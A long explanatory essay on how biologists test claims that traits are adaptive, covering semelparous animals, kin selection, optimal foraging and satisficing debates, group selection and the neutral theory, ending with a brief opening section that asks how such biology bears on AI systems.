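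The prediction is hard to test directly. In species where every adult dies after breeding, nobody can measure how many would have survived if they had put less effort into breeding. Biologists instead compare related species, or populations of one species, that differ in how often they breed.

Fisher and Salguero-Gómez found only one comparison between populations that checked the model's numbers. Large female desert woodrats in Death Valley have more young than small ones, but in the hottest summers they overheat and die after raising a litter. In cooler years females survive to breed again. Smith and Charnov calculated that in a hot year a smaller female would live longer but raise fewer young over two seasons than a large one raises in one.

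Death after breeding can also follow from caring for the young. The wolf spider *Geolycosa domifex* lays her first eggs at age three in a sealed burrow. She must open the burrow to let the young out, and wasps then kill more than 99 per cent of the mothers. Young Japanese hump earwigs eat their mother, and they survive poorly if researchers prevent it. The black lace-weaver spider has the most young over her life if her first brood eats her along with her unlaid eggs.

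A large reproductive effort doesn't always kill the parent, though. The Antarctic sea star *Neosmilaster georgianus* uses up its energy stores while brooding its young for months, then takes two years to recover before breeding again. Adults face little danger during those two years, so selection favours recovering.

### Why Pacific salmon die

Salmon use much of their energy swimming upstream, and a fish that returned to the sea would have to survive there and make the journey again. Biologists proposed that this leaves so little chance of a second spawning that selection favours putting everything into the first. They already knew that Pacific salmon die after spawning, so accounting for the deaths does not count as a successful prediction. But the explanation also implies that related fish with easier journeys should breed more than once and put less into each attempt.

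Crespi and Teo checked this in 2002 with 12 kinds of salmon and related fish that migrate from the sea and seven populations that live in fresh water. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez report that the freshwater fish, which travel short distances, bred repeatedly, were smaller, had smaller eggs and put less into breeding for their body size. The semelparous fish that made long, dangerous journeys had the largest bodies and eggs. Semelparous species use more than 70 per cent of their energy reserves in breeding, while species that breed repeatedly use less than 60 per cent.

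This is good evidence that a hard journey is associated with spawning only once, but it is weaker than the number of species suggests. Programmed death in females, meaning death caused by the body's own development, evolved only once in the salmon family, so, like the ten related birds with thick bills, the species that have it are not independent cases. Steelhead trout also migrate from the sea but can breed repeatedly. No comparison across the family has tested the explanation for males.

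Two other fish provide comparisons that don't depend on ancestry in the same way. In both, the fish that make the harder journey die after spawning. Male European conger eels live in deep water and breed more than once, while females travel there from shallower water, spawn once and die. Capelin, small northern fish, die after spawning in populations that migrate to the deep ocean, but can breed again in populations that spawn on beaches.

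### The males that die together

Antechinuses are small, insect-eating Australian marsupials. All the males in a population mate during the same short season when they are about 11 months old, and all die within two or three weeks. The females live in the same places and share nests with the males, but some survive to breed a second year.

The process that kills the males begins when their testosterone rises at maturity. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, then rise out of control. A male can go without food or sleep while he searches for females and mates for 12 to 14 hours at a time, using his own muscle as fuel. His immune system collapses, his tissues break down and he bleeds internally. Males that never mate die as well, but castrated males can survive. The survival of castrated males is strong evidence that the hormonal changes cause the deaths, but it doesn't explain why selection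 would favour those changes.

Charnov and Schaffer's model doesn't fit well here, because nothing in the surroundings seems to kill males and spare females. A second family of models doesn't require such a danger. Suppose a male that holds back fathers two young each season and has an even chance of living to the next. Over his life he will father four on average. If an all-out effort kills him, selection still favours it as long as he fathers more than four young in that season. This can happen if the last part of the effort adds the most young, as it might when rivals' sperm compete inside the same female.

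Biologists had proposed two explanations for the males' behaviour long before anyone compared species. Braithwaite and Lee suggested in 1979 that a yearly peak in insects limits females to one litter a year, so a male has only one short season to compete. They also thought few adult males would survive to a second season. Others proposed that competition between males' sperm was enough to explain the deaths.

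In 2013 the ecologist Diana Fisher and her colleagues tested both ideas on 52 species of insect-eating marsupials. Breeding seasons were shorter where the supply of insects was more predictable, and fewer males survived in species with short seasons. Male survival was also lower in species with larger testes and longer matings, both signs of sperm competition. In a separate experiment, Fisher and others found that female brown antechinuses benefited from mating with several males, because the males with the most competitive sperm fathered the young that survived best.

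Measurements of testes and insect numbers are independent of the deaths they help to explain, so they are much better support than a plausible story. The evidence is still a correlation between species. Nobody has compared how many young ordinary males father with how many are fathered by males that put less effort into breeding, and Fisher and Salguero-Gómez acknowledge that no one has thoroughly tested this second kind of model in animals.

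### The gland that stops an octopus eating

A female octopus usually guards a single clutch of eggs and dies around the time they hatch. *Cephalopods as Predators* reports that a brooding common octopus eats about 90 per cent less than before. *Deep-Sea Octopus (Graneledone boreopacifica) Conducts the Longest-Known Egg-Brooding Period of Any Animal* describes a female that stayed with her eggs for 53 months. Researchers never saw any sign of her feeding during that time.

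In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, two small hormone-producing organs near the eyes, from brooding female octopuses. *First known observations of brooding, development, and hatching of fertilized eggs* recounts that they abandoned their eggs, began to eat again and lived longer. *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* explains that the gland causes fasting through steroids and changes in insulin signalling. The female's decline is therefore not simply exhaustion from laying eggs.

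Living longer did not increase these females' fitness, because an octopus cannot regrow her ovaries and the survivors did not breed again. Once a female has laid her only clutch, she can add to her fitness only by helping it hatch. This explains why she guards the eggs, but not why she has only one clutch.

The usual explanation for why octopuses, squid and cuttlefish breed once and die is that their ancestors lost their shells, and fish then ate so many of the soft-bodied adults that few would have bred twice. Biologists proposed this after the fact and have not tested it across the group. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez found published explanations for roughly 1,020 semelparous species, and 96 per cent of those species have an explanation that relies on a high risk of death after breeding. But about 930 of the species are octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, so most of that 96 per cent depends on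 this one untested idea.

George Williams predicted that a species that had evolved programmed death after a single breeding could never evolve back to breeding repeatedly. The lesser Pacific striped octopus is a counterexample. Its ancestors bred once, but the female now matures her single lifetime supply of eggs in batches and lays them over a longer period.

### Males that offer themselves as food

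The male Australian redback spider is much smaller than the female. A few seconds after he begins to mate, he flips over so that his abdomen lands on her fangs. In about 65 per cent of matings, she starts to eat him while he is still transferring sperm. University of Toronto Magazine describes an earlier idea that the male dies to feed his offspring.

Andrade (1996), in *Sexual selection for male sacrifice in the Australian redback spider*, tested whether being eaten benefits males more directly, by letting them father more young. According to a textbook account reprinted in Zuihitsu's *Redback Spiders and the Meaning of Life*, Andrade gave each female two males in succession, timed the matings and worked out which male had fathered the young. Males that the females ate had mated for longer and fertilised more eggs than those they spared. Females that had eaten their first mate were also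 more likely to reject the second. University of Toronto Scarborough, where Andrade has a laboratory, says that males that get eaten father about twice as many young.

Whether that is worth dying for depends on the male's chance of mating again. Suppose a spared male gains one unit of paternity from each mating and an eaten male gains two. If the spared male has a 20 per cent chance of finding each further mate, he can expect 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25 units. Surviving would give him more paternity than being eaten only if that chance were above one half.

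Andrade later measured how many males die while searching for a mate. According to the magazine, 10 to 20 per cent survive to find one, and a second search is presumably about as dangerous. In *Risky mate search and male self-sacrifice in redback spiders*, Andrade (2003) concluded that this death rate and the gain in paternity were enough to favour self-sacrifice, even if males stayed fertile all their lives. They may not stay fertile, because the tips of their mating organs usually break off inside the female.

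People knew about the somersault before they could explain it, but the paternity test could have contradicted Andrade's hypothesis, and the data on deaths during searching came from a separate study. Researchers have measured both the gain and the loss in few of the other cases. There is also evidence that the somersault is heritable. Live Science's *Genetics triggers male black widows to blackflip into death, study finds* reports crosses between redbacks and the katipō, a close relative from New Zealand whose males do not somersault. The hybrids inherited the somersault in a simple pattern, apparently through the X chromosome.

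Redback males can also mate with females a few days short of adulthood, which do not eat them. *Neutral fitness outcomes contradict inferences of sexual ‘coercion’* found that 94 per cent of males somersaulted with adult females but only 12 per cent did so with the younger ones.

Of Andrade's two benefits, the female's reduced receptivity to new males is the less certain. In *Sexual and nonsexual cannibalism have different effects on offspring performance*, Boisseau, Wilder and Barry (2016) found that females that had eaten a mate were no less receptive to a new male, though they had only 16 such females and let each new male court for only 15 minutes. They also found that these females' young survived better and grew faster. Females that had eaten a dead male three days before mating gained no such advantage, so the extra meal alone doesn't explain it.

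### A somersault without a known benefit

Male brown widow spiders, of the same genus as the redback, make the same somersault. *Sexual cannibalism in the brown widow spider (Latrodectus geometricus)* (2008) concluded that it was a male strategy in this species too. But later work found that it shortens mating and does not make the female less likely to mate again, so neither of the redback's paternity benefits seems to apply.

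In *Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders*, Sentenská, Poy and colleagues (2025) tested another possibility, that the new position pushes the male's sperm-transferring organ further in. They froze mating pairs with liquid nitrogen and scanned them with X-rays. In all 13 pairs where they could trace the organ's full depth, it reached the same part of the female's sperm store, whether or not the male had somersaulted.

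Sentenská and colleagues conclude that the somersault must have some other advantage, probably connected with being eaten. They may be right, since no one has yet compared the paternity of males that do and don't somersault in this species. But "must" is too strong. Gould and Lewontin criticised biologists for this step, in which they assume that if one adaptive explanation fails, there is another. Brown widows might, for example, have inherited the somersault from an ancestor that gained from it. Biologists do not know whether the somersault evolved once or twice in the genus.

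The males' choice of mates is also hard to explain as an adaptation. Discover's *Male Brown Widow Spiders Prefer Older Ladies* describes an experiment in which males preferred older females, which lay fewer eggs and are more likely to eat them. The researchers found no benefit to the males and suggested that older females attract them by producing more scent.

In a more distant relative, the golden orb-web spider *Nephila plumipes*, females often eat their mates, but *Male copulation frequency, sperm competition and genital damage* reports no obvious gain in paternity for the males. A male's death during mating therefore does not by itself show that he gained by it, since the female may sometimes have simply eaten him as food.

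### Hamilton's rule

The salmon, the male antechinus and the redback are exceptions to the rule that organisms preserve themselves, but they fit the rule that a trait spreads if it passes on more gene copies than the alternatives do. In these three cases the extra copies are in the animal's own offspring. Its other relatives also carry copies of its genes.

In 1964 William Hamilton worked out when a gene can spread by making its bearer help relatives at its own expense. Selection favours the help if

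*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relatives have because of the help, and *r* is their relatedness to the helper. (This *c* is different from the *c* in the earlier formula, which stood for juvenile survival.) Relatedness measures how much more likely a relative is than a random member of the population to carry a copy of the helper's gene. It is a half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings and an eighth for first cousins.

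Suppose an animal that would have had two more offspring dies while driving off a predator. If this saves its full siblings, selection favours the behaviour only if they have more than four extra offspring in total. If it saves first cousins, they must have more than 16. Dying would rarely help kin enough to outweigh the loss of many future offspring, but an animal that will probably never breed has much less to lose.

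A honeybee worker is an animal of this kind. Her sting has barbs that catch in a mammal's skin, so when she pulls away it tears out of her body and she dies. The sting keeps pumping venom. Workers almost never have offspring while the colony has a queen, so suppose a worker loses only 0.001 expected offspring by dying. A queen mates with many males, and if ten of them father equal shares of her daughters, the average relatedness between workers is about 0.3. Suppose one sting has a 1 in 200 chance of saving the colony, and that a surviving colony will produce four more successful young. Then *b* is 0.02 and *rb* is 0.006, six times the loss. The colony also loses the worker's labour, but that matters little when it has tens of thousands of workers.

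These figures are invented, and measuring how much a single sting adds to a colony's future would be very hard. Biologists also explained the bee's death long after they knew about it. Darwin argued in 1859 that if stinging was useful to the community, selection could favour it even though it killed some members. He thought the barbs might have come from a boring tool in a remote ancestor. On that view, selection favoured a sting that stays in the enemy, and the bee's death is a side effect. The queen's sting supports the argument. She has all her future eggs to lose, and her sting has much smaller barbs and can be used repeatedly on rival queens.

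Some termites defend their colonies by bursting. Workers of the South American species *Neocapritermes taracua* carry blue crystals in pouches on their backs. When a worker bursts in a fight, the crystals mix with another secretion to make a sticky poison. Older workers carry more crystals, and their worn jaws make them worse at gathering food. This fits Hamilton's reasoning, because the colony loses less when an old worker dies. Researchers can measure jaw wear separately from the bursting.

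Hamilton suggested that the high relatedness between sisters in ants, bees and wasps could explain why sterile workers evolved so often in these insects. Males develop from unfertilised eggs, so full sisters have a relatedness of three quarters, more than a mother has to her own daughters. But a female's relatedness to her brothers is only a quarter, so if she helps to raise equal numbers of sisters and brothers, the average is one half, the same as for her own young. Termites also have workers, though their sex is not determined this way. Most biologists no longer think the three-quarters figure is the main explanation, although Hamilton's rule does not depend on it.

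### Ant pupae that signal their own infection

When a fungus infects a pupa of the invasive garden ant *Lasius neglectus*, adult workers tear open its cocoon, bite it and disinfect it. This kills the pupa before the fungus can spread. A single dead ant can produce up to 12 million spores, so the colony has a lot to gain. An earlier study, *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies*, found that workers identify infected pupae by chemicals on their surface, but it did not establish whether the pupae were signalling or the chemicals were only a by-product of infection or of the immune response.

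Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, reasoned that selection could favour a signal that leads to a pupa's death if the pupa is closely related to the rest of the colony and has little chance of reproducing. An infected worker pupa seems to meet both conditions, since workers produce no young and the infection will probably kill it. They expected that if the chemicals infected pupae give off were a costly signal, pupae would produce them only when workers were there to detect them, whereas a by-product of infection should appear whether or not workers were present.

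The researchers infected some pupae, left others healthy, and kept each one alone or with two adult workers. Workers rub their own chemicals onto pupae, so the researchers fed the workers sugar containing a heavier form of carbon, which made it possible to subtract their contribution. Among 323 worker pupae, two chemicals increased only in infected pupae kept with workers. Three immune genes became more active in all the infected pupae, with or without workers, so the immune response alone could not explain the increase in the chemicals.

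The team then coated healthy pupae with extract from either signalling or non-signalling pupae. Workers more often opened the cocoons of pupae coated with the signalling extract. The difference barely reached statistical significance for worker pupae, in a one-sided test, but was clearer for queen pupae. Together with the first experiment, this is good evidence of a real signal, and the researchers had worked out beforehand what results would count against it.

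Infected queen pupae did not produce the signal. They have far more to lose than workers, because a queen that recovers may found or join a colony and lay eggs. A queen pupa that did not signal a fatal infection would put the colony at risk. But the queens' infections peaked and then fell by almost two thirds, while the workers' infections kept growing, so the queen pupae apparently had no need to signal. The experiment could not show whether a queen pupa with a fatal infection would signal.

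Dawson and colleagues base their argument about kin on the close relatedness of ant workers in general. But the ants they studied came from populations whose colonies have many queens, which usually makes nestmates less closely related than in single-queen colonies. The signal could still have evolved in ancestors that lived in smaller families, or a small benefit could be enough because a dying pupa gives up almost nothing by signalling. To decide between these possibilities, biologists would need to measure relatedness in the nests and count how many more young a colony raises when its infected pupae signal.

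## When should a failed prediction be repaired, and when should the claim be given up?

An infected ant pupa that signals to the workers brings about its own death. A biologist who counted only the pupa's own offspring would not have predicted the signal, but one who also counted its relatives' offspring might. Biologists have repaired many failed predictions by changing the model in this way, and critics have asked whether any result could make biologists give up the claim that a trait is optimal.

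A year before the spandrels paper, Lewontin (1978) argued in *Adaptation* that an ingenious biologist can almost always find some adaptive explanation. One of his examples was Egbert Leigh's calculation of the best shape for a sponge. A sponge feeds by passing water over its cells, so it should throw the used water as far away as possible. Leigh found that real sponges have the most efficient shape. Lewontin pointed out that if the best shape had turned out to be finely branched, someone could have explained the mismatch by saying that real sponges compromise between feeding well and resisting the small fish that nibble them.

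Gordon Orians made such a repair. He found that birds carrying food back to a nest chose items closer to the most profitable size than they would have by chance, but not exactly that size. He suggested that they were also trying not to leave their young unguarded for too long.

Lewontin still thought biologists had good reason to keep looking for adaptations. If they said that selection explains some traits and that chance or side effects explain the rest, they could leave every difficult case on "the scrap heap of chance", and no evidence would count against that view. Orzack and Sober similarly argue in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* that non-adaptive stories are as easy to make up as adaptive ones, so if adaptationism is untestable, so is pluralism, which allows both kinds of explanation.

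### Assuming optimality and testing the model

John Maynard Smith gave the standard answer to the charge in a 1978 review. He accepted that biologists assume optimality when they build a model. They test the rest of the model, such as whether a behaviour serves the function they think it does. John Krebs and two colleagues wrote in 1983 that optimality models "do not test the proposition that animals are optimal".

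Biologists can reasonably assume that a trait is optimal and revise a failed model until it matches the data, but they can't then use the match as evidence that the trait is optimal. Suppose a biologist tries ten wrong models, and each has an independent one in ten chance of matching the data by luck. The chance that at least one will match is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Orzack and Sober therefore call optimality "a proposition to be proved". They see no justification for blaming every failed model on the biologist's misunderstanding of what the animal is optimising. They also require evidence from a biologist who says that a trait is not optimal.

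Astronomers faced the same choice when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. They kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without it. The two repairs were equally sensible when astronomers proposed them, and they could only learn which was right by looking for the planets.

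### Changing the currency

A biologist may have chosen the wrong currency to stand in for fitness. Nonacs and Dill (1993), in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, describe a case in the ant *Lasius pallitarsis*. They offered colonies two sources of liquid food, a rich one where foragers risked death and a weaker one that was safe. The difference in energy between the two did not significantly predict which source the ants used.

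Nonacs and Dill proposed that colonies were maximising growth, meaning the weight of new brood minus the weight of workers that died. They had separately measured how much brood a colony produced from each load of each diet, and found that colonies fed the full-strength diet did not grow significantly faster than colonies fed the same diet at half strength. The expected difference in growth accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the ants' choices. Colonies used both sources equally when the extra growth from the better food roughly made up for the workers lost in getting it.

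The measurements of growth did not come from the choices they were meant to explain, so the new currency could have failed just as energy had. The new currency would have been much less convincing if Nonacs and Dill had worked out the value of each diet from how often the ants chose it.

Other changes of currency need this kind of support too. Stephens gave up strict rate maximising partly because animals prefer food that comes soon. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses between a small reward after a short delay and a larger one after a longer delay, and the researchers adjust the wait before the next choice so that both options take the same total time. An animal maximising its long-term rate would take the larger reward, yet animals often take the sooner one. A biologist might explain this by supposing that delayed food in the wild is often lost to rivals or interruptions. To support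 that explanation, the biologist would have to measure how often such losses happen, then check whether species that lose more food are more impatient.

### Adding a constraint

A model can also fail because it leaves out a limit on the animal. Moose on Isle Royale, in Lake Superior, eat aquatic plants, although these provide less energy than land plants for the space they take up in the gut. In 1978 Gary Belovsky explained this by adding a need for sodium, which is scarce in the island's land plants and plentiful in its aquatic plants. He estimated the moose's sodium requirement, gut capacity and available feeding time, then calculated the mixture of plants that would provide the most energy within those limits. The moose's actual diet was close to this mixture.

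The moose could have eaten a quite different mixture, so this was a real test. But Huggard argued in 1994 that Belovsky's predictions for moose and other plant-eaters fitted better than they should have, given how imprecisely biologists could measure the limits. An experiment would be more convincing. If moose go into the water for sodium, those with a salt lick should spend less time there.

Richard Cowie made a similar repair without the measurements. In 1977 he found that great tits stayed longer in patches of food than the marginal value theorem predicted. He then allowed for the different amounts of energy that searching and travelling use, and the revised prediction did not differ significantly from the data. Pierce and Ollason complain that he should have measured this energy use in an experiment before concluding that the birds foraged optimally. Cowie's explanation was plausible,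 but they are right that the improved fit was weak evidence for it.

### Changing whose fitness counts

Hamilton's rule counts the offspring of relatives as well as the animal's own. A biologist free to choose which relatives to count and how large the benefit was could use the rule to explain almost any sacrifice. But relatedness can be measured, and in 1976 Robert Trivers and Hope Hare used it to make a new prediction about ants.

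If the queen has mated once, workers are three times as closely related to their sisters as to their brothers, while the queen is equally related to her sons and daughters. If the workers control how the colony uses its food, they should put three times as much into new queens as into males. At that ratio, each gram of male has on average three times as many offspring as each gram of queen, which exactly offsets the workers' lower relatedness to males. If the queen controls the food, the colony should invest equally in both.

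Trivers and Hare compared the total weight of the queens and males that different ant species produced. The ratio of queens to males was roughly three to one in ordinary ants, though it varied a lot. It was closer to one to one in slave-making ants, whose brood is raised by workers from another species. Those workers are unrelated to the brood and gain nothing by favouring either sex.

Richard Alexander and Paul Sherman objected that ants might produce extra females because brothers compete for mates, as they do in fig wasps. A 1994 study by Liselotte Sundström helped to separate the explanations. In the wood ant *Formica truncorum*, some queens mate once and others several times, and workers are less closely related to their sisters when the queen has mated several times. Sundström reported that colonies with once-mated queens produced mostly females, while the others produced mostly males.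 Competition between brothers would not explain why sex ratios differ between colonies in the same population.

### "A complete waste of time"

Pierce and Ollason thought that repairs like these could not save optimal foraging theory. Their 1987 paper lists eight objections, the most important of which is that foraging isn't a separate activity. Selection would maximise an animal's feeding rate only if feeding faster never made it worse at anything else. Once a biologist explains slow feeding by the need to watch for predators, they no longer have any reason to expect either feeding or watching to be at its maximum.

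This is a good objection to models that count only energy. It is weaker against the ant experiment, which measured food and danger by their effects on the same quantity, colony growth. Lewontin had also worried that biologists would end up seeing "the whole organism as being adapted to the whole environment", but he thought they could avoid this because selection can change some traits without doing too much damage to others. Otherwise, fish, whales, penguins and sea snakes could not have separately evolved flattened fins, flukes, paddles or bodies for swimming.

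Pierce and Ollason also argue that evolution can't solve problems as a designer does, because the problem keeps changing. As the vertebrate eye evolved, its function changed along with its structure. They conclude that the idea of an optimal eye misrepresents evolution. But a biologist who says that a trait is locally optimal is comparing it only with the variants available at the time, and doesn't have to claim that it always had the same function.

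Their later objections concern how biologists carried out the tests. Some researchers used animals that plainly did not meet a model's assumptions, such as testing a model of random search on animals that search systematically. Others tested predictions that rival models also made. This second problem affects even the theory's greatest success, the finding that animals stay longer in patches when the patches are further apart. Stephens reports John McNamara's argument that any model in which animals maximise their feeding rate will predict this trend. Confirming it therefore gives little support to any particular model.

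They also point out that poor data make a model look better. Suppose a model predicts that birds will stay 10 minutes at a bush, but they stay 12 on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes. In a sample of nine birds, the two-minute difference is only 1.2 standard errors, so a statistical test would not reject the model. In a sample of 100 birds, it would be four standard errors, and the test would reject the model. If researchers count the lack of a significant difference as success, a wrong model is more likely to pass when the sample is small.

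Some biologists defended the models as useful guides to research even if the predictions were wrong. Pierce and Ollason call this defense "simply an excuse for failure" and compare the repaired models to the circles that astronomers once added to their earth-centered model of planetary orbits. The circles made the predictions accurate, but the model was still wrong to put the earth at the center.

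Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied in the same issue with *Evolutionary insights should not be wasted*. They agreed only with objections toward the end of Pierce and Ollason's list, which they considered real but already well-known problems. They thought the earlier objections misunderstood the logic of optimality models and amounted to an attack on the use of theory in science. For example, Pierce and Ollason had said that fitness explains nothing if it just means reproductive output. Stearns and Schmid-Hempel answered that each model gives fitness a precise technical meaning, and that in population genetics it is the quantity that best predicts changes in gene frequencies. They added that every science has some circular axioms at its core, which scientists judge by their usefulness.

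The reply is convincing on the meaning of fitness. But a field with sound logic can still have few good tests, and Stearns and Schmid-Hempel partly conceded the objections that matter most for finding out whether animals actually forage optimally.

### Animals that settle for enough

In 1992, David Ward suggested a different response to the failures. He thought optimal foraging theory lacked a rival, and proposed satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Ward cited the ants as an example, because their colonies grew about equally well on full-strength and half-strength food, so having no preference between the two did them little harm.

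Nonacs and Dill replied that the ants did have a preference, because colonies consistently favoured the stronger source when the two differed only in strength. Ward had also cited a study of ground squirrels in which 63 per cent chose the best diet and the other 37 per cent had fewer young. Nonacs and Dill asked whether he would still call it satisficing if 99 per cent chose the best diet. If one imperfect animal is enough to support satisficing, no realistic result could refute it.

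They made the same complaint about Ward's definitions of satisficing. If it means doing enough to survive and reproduce, every living species does it. If it means meeting some minimum, a biologist can say that any animal that turns down food has already met it. If it means using a quick rule because there is no time to find the best answer, a good quick rule is the best option under that constraint, so the model is still an optimality model.

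That last argument has a drawback for Nonacs and Dill, because it allows any rival that works to be counted as an optimality model. They admit that a perfectly adapted animal leaves the most offspring by definition, and say that ecologists shouldn't try to test this general claim. They defend only the specific models, which can fail. In their experiment, the models in which ants maximise energy or minimise deaths failed.

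*Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior* (Carmel and Ben-Haim, 2005) answers the objection that satisficing predicts nothing. In its model, an animal needs a certain amount of food and isn't sure how much each place will provide. It chooses the place where its estimate could be furthest off and it would still get enough food.

Suppose a bird expects 1,000 joules if it spends the rest of the day on its present bush. It expects 1,200 joules elsewhere, less 100 for the journey. Under the marginal value theorem it should move, because 1,100 is more than 1,000. But if the bird needs only 300 joules, staying will be enough even if it finds 70 per cent less food than expected (1 − 300/1,000), while moving will be enough only if the shortfall is no more than 67 per cent (1 − 400/1,200). The bird should therefore stay. If it needs 800 joules, the figures are 20 per cent for staying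 and 25 per cent for moving, so it should move. Animals that don't need much should stay longer than the theorem predicts.

Carmel and Ben-Haim compared this prediction with 26 studies, 24 of which Nonacs had also reviewed. In 19 the animals stayed longer than the theorem predicted, in four they stayed about as long as it predicted, and in three their behaviour contradicted both models. This answers the charge that satisficing can't be tested, but it is modest evidence that animals satisfice, because biologists already knew that animals overstay, and danger or imprecise timing could also explain it. Carmel and Ben-Haim could not measure how much food the animals needed. They inferred from the mild conditions in which researchers kept the animals that they did not need much, but in some of the experiments the animals were at only 80 to 90 per cent of their normal weight.

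A better test would vary how much food the same animals need. The satisficing model predicts that they will overstay less as their needs increase, while the simple theorem predicts no change. Even if the satisficing model passed, one could call it an optimality model whose currency is safety from a shortfall, but the name matters less than whether the prediction holds.

### For the good of the species

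In other cases biologists stopped repairing a claim and gave it up, at least as a general explanation. One such claim was that animals behave for the good of their species or group. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards defended it at length in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He argued that animals avoid eating too much of their food supply by limiting their own numbers. On his account, gathering in flocks at dusk lets starlings judge how crowded they are, and they breed less when there are too many of them.

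George Williams attacked this reasoning in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Groups of restrained animals might last longer, but within each group, unrestrained animals will leave more young. If they leave 5 per cent more each generation, pass the trait on, and start as 1 per cent of the group, they will be the majority after about 94 generations. Selection between groups could prevent this only if unrestrained groups died out fast enough and few unrestrained animals moved into the restrained ones. Williams thought these conditions were rare.

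Williams also insisted that a benefit to the group is not enough to show that a trait evolved for the group. Speed may benefit a herd of deer even if each deer is fast only because its own ancestors escaped predators. He proposed the sex ratio as a test. A population that needs to grow would do best with many females and few males, whereas selection on individuals should usually produce about equal numbers. In the species for which he had good data, the numbers were about equal.

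Experiments on brood size supported the same conclusion. Wynne-Edwards would expect birds to be able to raise more chicks than they do. David Lack had argued that birds lay the number of eggs that yields the most surviving young, and Christopher Perrins tested this by adding chicks to swifts' nests. Pairs with four chicks, more than swifts normally have, raised fewer young in total than pairs with three. In many other species, parents can raise extra chicks, so their normal broods might look like restraint, but researchers found that the extra chicks harmed some of these parents later. Kestrels with enlarged broods, for instance, tended to die sooner. Lack's model needed a new currency, the number of young raised over a lifetime, and measurements of the parents' survival supported the change.

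Selection between groups can still matter under the right conditions. When two wasp mothers share a patch, the one with fewer sons does worse than her neighbour, but her trait can still spread because their patch produces more daughters than others. Williams later accepted that such female-biased sex ratios result from selection between groups. In the 1990s William Muir bred hens according to how well their whole cage did, and within a few generations far fewer birds died in crowded cages. Biologists gave up the habit of assuming that a trait that benefits the group evolved for that reason.

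### Changes that selection did not cause

Biologists also gave up the assumption that selection causes most differences in DNA and proteins. In 1968 Motoo Kimura compared the same proteins in different mammals and estimated that, across the whole genome, a new change had spread through a species about every two years. J. B. S. Haldane had calculated that selection could spread only about one change every 300 generations, because each requires the deaths of many animals without it. Kimura concluded that most of the changes must be neutral, neither helping nor harming the animal, and had spread by drift.

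The mathematics of neutral change is simple. In a population of *N* animals there are 2*N* copies of each gene. If each copy has a chance μ of a neutral mutation per generation, 2*N*μ new mutations arise. Each has a chance of 1/(2*N*) of eventually replacing all the other versions, so the rate of replacement is

2*N*μ × 1/(2*N*) = μ

For neutral mutations, population size cancels out. For mutations with an advantage *s*, each of which has about a 2*s* chance of spreading, the rate is 4*Ns*μ, which depends on both population size and the size of the advantage.

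Haldane's limit turned out to be a weak argument for the neutral theory, because it depends on how selection acts on many genes at once, but later evidence was better. If most changes are neutral, the parts of a protein that matter least should change fastest, since mutations there do the least harm. Fibrinopeptides, small fragments that the body discards when blood clots, change very quickly. Histone H4, a protein that packages DNA, differs between peas and cows in only two of its 102 amino acids. Around 1980 biologists began to study pseudogenes, which are broken copies of genes. The neutral theory would have failed this test if pseudogenes changed slowly, but they change very fast too.

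Lewontin wrote in 1978 that geneticists were sharply divided, but that the evidence favoured drift as the explanation for much of the change in proteins. Support for selection has since grown somewhat. In 2002 Nick Smith and Adam Eyre-Walker estimated that selection had favoured about 45 per cent of the protein changes between two species of fruit fly, though estimates for humans are much lower. These estimates use the neutral theory, because they measure how far the data depart from what drift would produce.

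Michael Lynch extended the argument to the structure of genomes, most fully in *The Origins of Genome Architecture* (2007). Many genes contain introns, stretches that a cell must cut out before it can make the protein. Suppose an extra intron creates 30 places where a mutation would disable the gene, and each place mutates once in 100 million copies. The intron then lowers fitness by 0.0000003. In a population of 10,000, 2*Ns* is 0.006, so whether the intron spreads depends on drift. In a population of 100 million with the same mutation rate, 2*Ns* is 60, and selection will tend to remove the intron.

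Large animals have small populations and many introns, as Lynch's argument implies. But in 2010 Kenneth Whitney and Theodore Garland reported that the link between population size and genome structure disappeared when they accounted for shared ancestry. Lynch disputed their methods. His explanation therefore still needs the same kind of evidence as adaptive explanations do.

The retreat was mostly confined to molecules, which Orzack and Sober leave out of their definition of adaptationism.

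### How the main claims have fared

| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers should have fewer sons when brothers compete for mates | Confirmed in direction | Sex ratios usually shift as predicted but often miss the predicted number |
| Animals stay longer at a patch of food when the next is further away | Confirmed | It held almost everywhere researchers looked |
| Weak selection late in life allows ageing | Confirmed | Fruit flies evolved longer lives when only old flies could breed |
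| Selection can favour sacrifice that helps kin | Confirmed | Relatedness predicted new facts about ant colonies |
| Animals gather energy as fast as they can | Narrowed | Danger and hunger also affect what is best |
| A dangerous life leads to faster ageing | Narrowed | It depends on which ages suffer most from crowding |
| Selection raises a population's mean fitness | Narrowed | It can fail when genes interact or individuals compete |
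| Animals limit their breeding for the good of the species | Abandoned as a general rule | Selection within groups is usually stronger, and individual advantage explains the evidence better |
| Selection causes most molecular variation | Abandoned | The least important parts of molecules change fastest |

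## Do facts about evolved organisms tell us anything about AI systems?

Biologists tested their claims about useful traits on organisms that natural selection had shaped over millions of years. AI systems have no such history, but biology could still be relevant to them in three ways. First, selection may act on AI systems too. Second, survival and resources may help a machine for the same reasons they help an animal, however the machine was produced. Third, the two subjects may share only a problem of method, because in both, people infer what exists from what would be useful. An objection to one of these comparisons may not apply to the others.

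### Intelligence without an instinct to survive

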